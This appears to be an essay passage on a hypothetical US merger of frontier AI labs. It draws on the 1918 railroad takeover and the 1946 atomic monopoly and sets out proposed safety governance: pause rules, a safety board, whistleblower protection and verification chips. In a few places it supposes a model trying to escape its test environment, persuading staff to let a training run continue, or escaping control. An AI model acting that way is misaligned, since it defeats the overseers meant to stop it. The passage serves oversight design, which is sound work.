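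Under the Federal Control Act, the government would normally pay a railroad company up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and it kept any income above that. A company that couldn't agree on a figure could receive up to 90% of the estimated amount while it took its claim to three referees and then to a court. The government also had to return the lines in about the same condition. By September 1918 the companies still hadn't agreed on a contract, and the government had advanced them $203.7 million, partly to cover dividends, debts and back pay.

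Anthropic would get nothing under that formula, because it has been losing money. The president could agree to different terms if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair, and an AI law would need a similar exception.

The quickest gains came from sharing what already existed. Baltimore & Ohio trains began to use the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in New York, and passengers could travel to Washington on either company's trains with the same ticket. The government cancelled passenger trains that had run more than 47 million miles a year. It also found a freight route from Los Angeles to Dallas that was over 500 miles shorter than one the companies had used heavily. At the takeover, eastern lines had about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, and by September the excess had gone. Standardisation was slower. American railroads reportedly had 2,023 styles of freight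 car, and the government chose 12 types and ordered 100,000 cars. After eight months, manufacturers were only about to start delivering them.

McAdoo was judging his own work. He admitted that the winter had been unusually severe, so some of the backlog would probably have cleared by spring anyway. He also claimed to run the railroads with 400 fewer senior officers, but he didn't count the 136 new administrators listed in his own table, so the net reduction was 264.

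The takeover was expensive. McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25%, but he also raised the lowest wages by as much as 43%, and the railroads spent more than they earned. Time reported an official estimate of a $1.12 billion shortfall over 26 months, more than twice the $500 million that Congress had set aside in 1918. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the lines, and the companies claimed $768 million for poor maintenance.

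The government gave the railroads back on 1 March 1920, under the *Transportation Act of 1920*. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment reasonably successful but controversial, and notes that the government didn't repeat it in the Second World War. It took only nominal control, for about three weeks in the winter of 1943–44, to prevent a strike. Privately managed railroads carried 62 billion ton-miles of freight a month during that war, up from 23 billion at the low point in 1938, so a takeover wasn't the only way to keep an army supplied.

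A merged AI lab could expect some of the same quick savings as the railroads under Wilson. It could share chips as the railroads shared freight cars, and end duplicate training runs as they cancelled duplicate trains. But one railroad's freight cars could already run on another's tracks, and managers could measure success by counting stranded cars. A joint AI model would still have to be designed. Wilson also wanted more rail traffic, and many of the managers he displaced had asked for help. A government that merged the labs because of a danger might want less AI development, and the labs' managers might be in court trying to stop the merger.

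### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than the railroad takeover, because it created a state monopoly with no end date. On 1 January 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project from the army. The government owned the material for bombs and reactors and almost all the plants that made it. Private companies ran many of the plants under contract, but Congress didn't let them own reactors until 1954 or the fuel until 1964.

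The nuclear monopoly was easier to create than a merged AI lab would be, because there was very little private business to take over. The government had paid for the plants, and no company was selling nuclear power. Anyone who wanted to compete needed uranium and a huge factory. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, have private owners and many millions of customers, and anyone who obtains a copy of their weights can run their models.

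Even so, many senior scientists left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and returned to universities soon after the war. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, later recalled that when he inspected the stockpile in early 1947, he found probably one bomb that would have worked. This is good evidence for jhallard's argument, since the government owned everything and was still short of usable weapons.

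The Act also cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. A secret American AI project might repeat the mistake with Google DeepMind's staff in London. If it admitted only American citizens, it would exclude many of the people it needed.

### Which safety features could exist on the first day?

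Hastings-Woodhouse designed seven safety features for a government AGI project, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her design doesn't depend on how suddenly the project begins. In an emergency takeover, the government could get parts of most features working immediately, but the parts that limit the project's leaders need preparation.

| Feature | Possible on the first day | Needed beforehand |
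|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports and an emergency line to the White House | Tests for each dangerous ability, and legal protection for dissent |
| Pause protocols | A rule that any technical employee can stop a training run | Agreed danger levels, and a way to show that a model is safe |
| Board oversight | Advisers whom the president can ignore | An act of Congress and confirmed members |
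| Audit and risk monitoring | Two small teams from existing evaluators | An inspector general with technical staff |
| Geopolitics division | A group of intelligence officers and diplomats | Detailed plans for likely crises |
| Verification project | Research into inspections and satellite monitoring | Chips that can prove how their owner uses them |
| Automated research plan | A temporary limit on what AI may do alone | Tested rules and enough human reviewers |

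Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals and whenever a model showed a listed ability. They would also report each time they increased "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A merged project could adopt OpenAI's rule, the strictest of the three, on its first day. It could also copy the government's system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

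The pause rule gives junior staff a lot of power. An employee who saw a model trying to escape its test environment could ask a designated colleague to stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade them to let it continue. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and eventually the board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. A saboteur could abuse the rule, so she also suggests a weaker version in which employees can only request a pause. The stronger version seems better for a hurried merger, because managers from different labs won't yet know whose warnings to trust.

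The project would also stop at checkpoints, such as the start of training and a model's first internal use. To continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and win the support of more than a simple majority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that obeyed this rule from its first day would therefore have to stop training such models. That would suit a takeover meant to improve safety, but a president who had merged the labs to beat China would probably drop the rule.

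Only Congress could make the safety board hard to drop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to have binding legal authority over technical safety, while elected officials keep control of strategy. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, at most three from one party, and the president appoints them with Senate confirmation. Filling a board this way could take months. A consolidation law could create the AI board while labs are still competing, so that confirmed members are ready when a model crosses the threshold.

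Dissenters also need legal protection in advance. Under her plan, a panel of technical experts would have to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative could argue the case so the employee could stay anonymous. But nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower law covers such channels. The law for government contractors protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. A merger would make this protection more important, because a researcher who lost their job could no longer go to a rival American lab.

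Limiting automated research requires reviewers as well as rules. If AI made the project's research 30 times as fast, Hastings-Woodhouse reckons that people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. A review team of 20 would then have to grow to 600, as many people as the whole joint venture in the Tern example. The project could cap the speed-up until it had hired enough reviewers.

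### What would stay outside the merger?

An American merger would leave foreign labs free to continue, and it couldn't recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would reach the danger threshold about four months after the first closed model, probably before the merged project had trained anything.

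The merger could widen that gap if the project stopped selling access to its best models, because some open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed American models. But The Cairo Review argues that American control would make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't switch them off. Their developers would then take users and influence from American companies.

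The usual reply is that a merged project could use its lead for safety work. It could adopt one set of pause thresholds without giving an advantage to a less careful American competitor. If officials stopped the training runs in the first week, the labs' existing safety teams could use most of the estimated eight-month lead over China to study the models they already had. But if officials insisted on building a joint model first, the integration could easily use up the whole lead.

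The time the lead provides also depends on the danger. If the concern is that novices could make pathogens, the project has about four months before an open-weight model can help them too, and it should probably spend those months on defences such as vaccines and screening DNA orders. If the concern is an AI that automates its own development and escapes control, the project has until another lab is able and willing to build one, which might be closer to eight months.

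Rivals might also mistake the merger for military mobilization. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts often regard China's private labs as effectively nationalized. A merger under the Defense Production Act would strengthen the Chinese suspicion, and Beijing might try to sabotage the American project as well as consolidate its own labs.

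Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that planners prepare for this in advance, including for a threat of nuclear strikes. If the project paused over a credible danger, the planners would tell China, ideally show it evidence, and seek a treaty. They would work separately from the people building the AI, so that nobody had a reason to exaggerate China's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

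China would still have to take the pause largely on trust. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical trace. Satellites might show how much power a data centre uses, but safety experiments could use as much as training a new model. By one estimate that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, it would take about 18 months to build a convincing prototype of a chip that could prove which of the two a site was running. Deploying such chips might be several years away. The government could start that work while the labs were still competing, and perhaps share it with China. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions while they were still rivals.
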